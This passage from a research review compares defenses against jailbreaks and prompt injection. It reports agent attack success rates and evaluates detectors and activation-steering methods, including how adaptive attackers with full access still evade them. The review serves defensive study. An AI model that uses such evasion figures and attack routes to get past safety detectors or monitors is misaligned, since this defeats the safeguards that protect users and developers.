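Repeated attempts can also defeat defenses trained on examples. Training with guidelines protected the 8B model in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* against most single attempts, but PAIR, an attack that keeps trying, still succeeded on about two-thirds of requests. On-policy consistency training worked far better against a persistent attacker, but that attacker had learned from the same kind of role play as the defense.

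### Long conversations, other languages and images

A model can get worse at handling single messages without getting worse at handling conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Such claims are one of the oldest jailbreaking techniques, so a newer model can get worse at resisting even a familiar attack.

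Adding safety instructions to the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in both settings, and Anthropic found the same for Opus 5. Including a single refusal in the prompt similarly helped against very different attacks. But the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 results don't show what either model learned from examples of manipulation, because a system card measures the combined effect of all the training.

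Among the defenses that use examples, SafeEnd has the strongest results in conversations, and its one example contains no manipulation. The Rapid Response guard was also tested against Crescendo, a conversational attack, but only after training on it. Nobody appears to have published results on long conversations for Cognitive-Driven Defense, Safety Chain-of-Thought, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines or the training on trick questions.

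Results in other languages conflict. Safety Chain-of-Thought reduced the success of translated requests to 2% or less, but the varied attacks in *CHASE* left one model slightly more vulnerable to them. All these studies used text, so they give no evidence about harmful requests in pictures or recordings.

### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending email or operating a browser. It often has to read text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, which makes it a natural target for prompt injection.

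OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much it can matter whether an attack is made directly or hidden in material that an agent reads. In August 2026, direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Hidden attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The rates for the other two versions were 3.32% and 2.94%. The direct and hidden tests used different attacks, so the route may not explain the whole gap.

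How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 tries when it worked as a coding agent. When it operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-try rate of 7% for coding, or 2% with safeguards, and a figure of about 31% for browsing without safeguards. The coding rate probably rose from zero to 7% because the test was harder, so these figures don't show a trend.

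For Opus 5, the attack success rate in the browser was 0% across 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, this result is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

Safeguards can also protect an agent more than its training does. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Better training examples could have changed only the model's own behavior. The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of attackers. Anthropic allowed 100 attempts in each environment, so the same rate could mean that one environment failed many times or that most failed once.

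The evidence on teaching by example is thinnest for agents. None of the studies of explained refusals or attack decompositions reported testing an agent that reads untrusted text. Khan and P came closest by training Laya on messages with planted instructions, but Laya only labels messages and can't act on them. A model that recognizes a wizard in a user's message might treat the same wizard in an email as more text to summarize.

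### Defenses that use no attack examples

A developer could avoid the problem of transfer by not teaching particular attacks. This would work best if all attacks exploited the same weakness inside the model. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that attacks do share a weakness, because they all suppress a single "refusal feature" in the model's internal activity. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that attacks vary more than this, because the attack that hid requests in code also left little sign that the model had detected any harm.

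Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built a detector that follows a message through the model's layers. It needs 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones for reference, but no jailbreaks. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, the detector sorts the reference prompts by how close their internal activity is to that of the new message.
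2. It records how far down the list the nearest harmless prompts appear. If the three closest prompts are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 4. In practice, the detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.
3. It compares the sequence of ranks across layers with the sequences that harmless prompts produce, and flags unusual ones.

A harmless message should stay near other harmless messages at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to be near harmful messages at some layers and harmless ones at others.

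The researchers tried ten attacks on four models. The detector's AUC averaged 0.94, against 0.85 for the best rival. Its lead was larger in the worst case: its lowest AUC for any attack on any model was 0.84, against 0.62 for that rival. On requests translated into Zulu, its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95. It averaged 0.94 and 0.92 on two models that accept images, but the researchers first replaced its reference prompts with pairs of images and text, so this test doesn't show whether the original prompts would work for images.

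The researchers also gave an attacker full access to the model and the detector. Against four earlier detectors, an average of 60% of attacks on Llama 2 and 88% of attacks on Vicuna produced a harmful answer without being detected. With the new detector, these rates fell to 17% and 13%, and no version of the attack on Llama 2 succeeded more than 19% of the time.

The true success rate could be higher than that 19%. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the share of attacks that worked by the share that escaped detection, which assumes that the two are independent. In one version, 38% worked and 48% escaped, for a product of 18%. If every attack that worked also escaped, the true figure would be 38%. The attacker also had to optimize an approximation, because ranks change in jumps rather than smoothly. A better search might therefore succeed more often, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger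 attacks could defeat the method.

The main drawback is false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 93% of one kind of attack. With it set to flag 0.1%, the detector caught only 19%. If 100 of every 10,000 messages were attacks of this kind, the looser setting would catch 93 of them and flag 495 harmless messages, while the stricter one would catch 19 and flag about 10 harmless messages.

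The detector flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, but a quarter of its harmless references came from the same collection as those prompts. The researchers also warn that it may flag harmless role play. Testing it on a harmless message in Zulu would also be useful, because it flags whatever looks unlike its references.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that resembles an attack decomposition of each new message. One model extracts the parts of a request and how they fit together, then rebuilds the request from that outline alone. A disguise tends to lose something in the process, so a mismatch between the original and rebuilt requests is a warning sign. A separate check looks for harm in the original wording.

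With a 72-billion-weight model doing this work, the average attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 3.3%, and the system blocked about 2% of harmless prompts. But protection was again uneven, as 10% of attacks still succeeded on one test set and only 0.1% on another. The checks require several extra model calls for each message, though they can run while the main model writes its answer. Yin and colleagues included adaptive attacks, but the attacker saw only the system's inputs and outputs. They excluded images, tools and agents.

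*Steering Beyond the Support* simulates attacks inside the model instead of writing them. The method starts from the activity that a refused request produces and pushes it in many directions to imitate a successful jailbreak. It then trains a second component to move such activity back toward refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six classical kinds of attack. That figure doesn't give the worst case, and testing a fixed set of classical attacks doesn't show what happens when someone searches for activity that the simulation missed.

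### A defense that depends on the model

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, change the model's activity while it writes. Their method monitors attention entropy, which is high when the model draws on many earlier tokens about equally and low when it concentrates on a few. It compares this entropy with its level while the model was processing the prompt. A large and lasting increase raises a control signal C, which sets a multiplier for the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal activity:

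multiplier = 1 − β × C, kept between −1 and 1

If β is 4, a weak signal of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 0.6, which shrinks the layer's changes. A signal of 0.5 gives −1, which reverses them. The signal doesn't establish that a request is harmful, and the method has no built-in direction for refusal.

The table shows attack success rates over seven kinds of attack. The worst attack is the most successful one in each condition.

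| Model | Average before | Average after | Worst attack before | Worst attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 100% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 100% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.3% | 36.7% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 31.6% | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.0% | 15.4% | 70% | 66% |

Dang and colleagues based their main comparison with other defenses on the first three models. On those models, TERM did very well even in the worst case, and the models refused between 0.6% and 6.8% of harmless prompts that look harmful. On the other three, at least one attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time or more. The researchers choose the layer separately for each model by comparing harmful requests with school math problems. These two kinds of prompts differ in much more than harm, so a layer that separates them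 well may not be the best place to stop a jailbreak.

Llama kept 94% of its normal speed with TERM, and the quality of its ordinary answers hardly changed. The developer needs access to the model's internals to use TERM. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers and long conversations to future work.

The ReNeLLM attack allows a rough comparison between TERM and training on decompositions. It succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 1% of the time after Cognitive-Driven Defense, which had trained on it, and 2% of the time with TERM, which used no attack examples. The studies used different judges, but in both the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defense. On Qwen3-8B, however, ReNeLLM still succeeded 86% of the time with TERM. A defense that uses no attack examples doesn't have to generalize from one attack to another, but developers still have to check whether it transfers to a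 new model.
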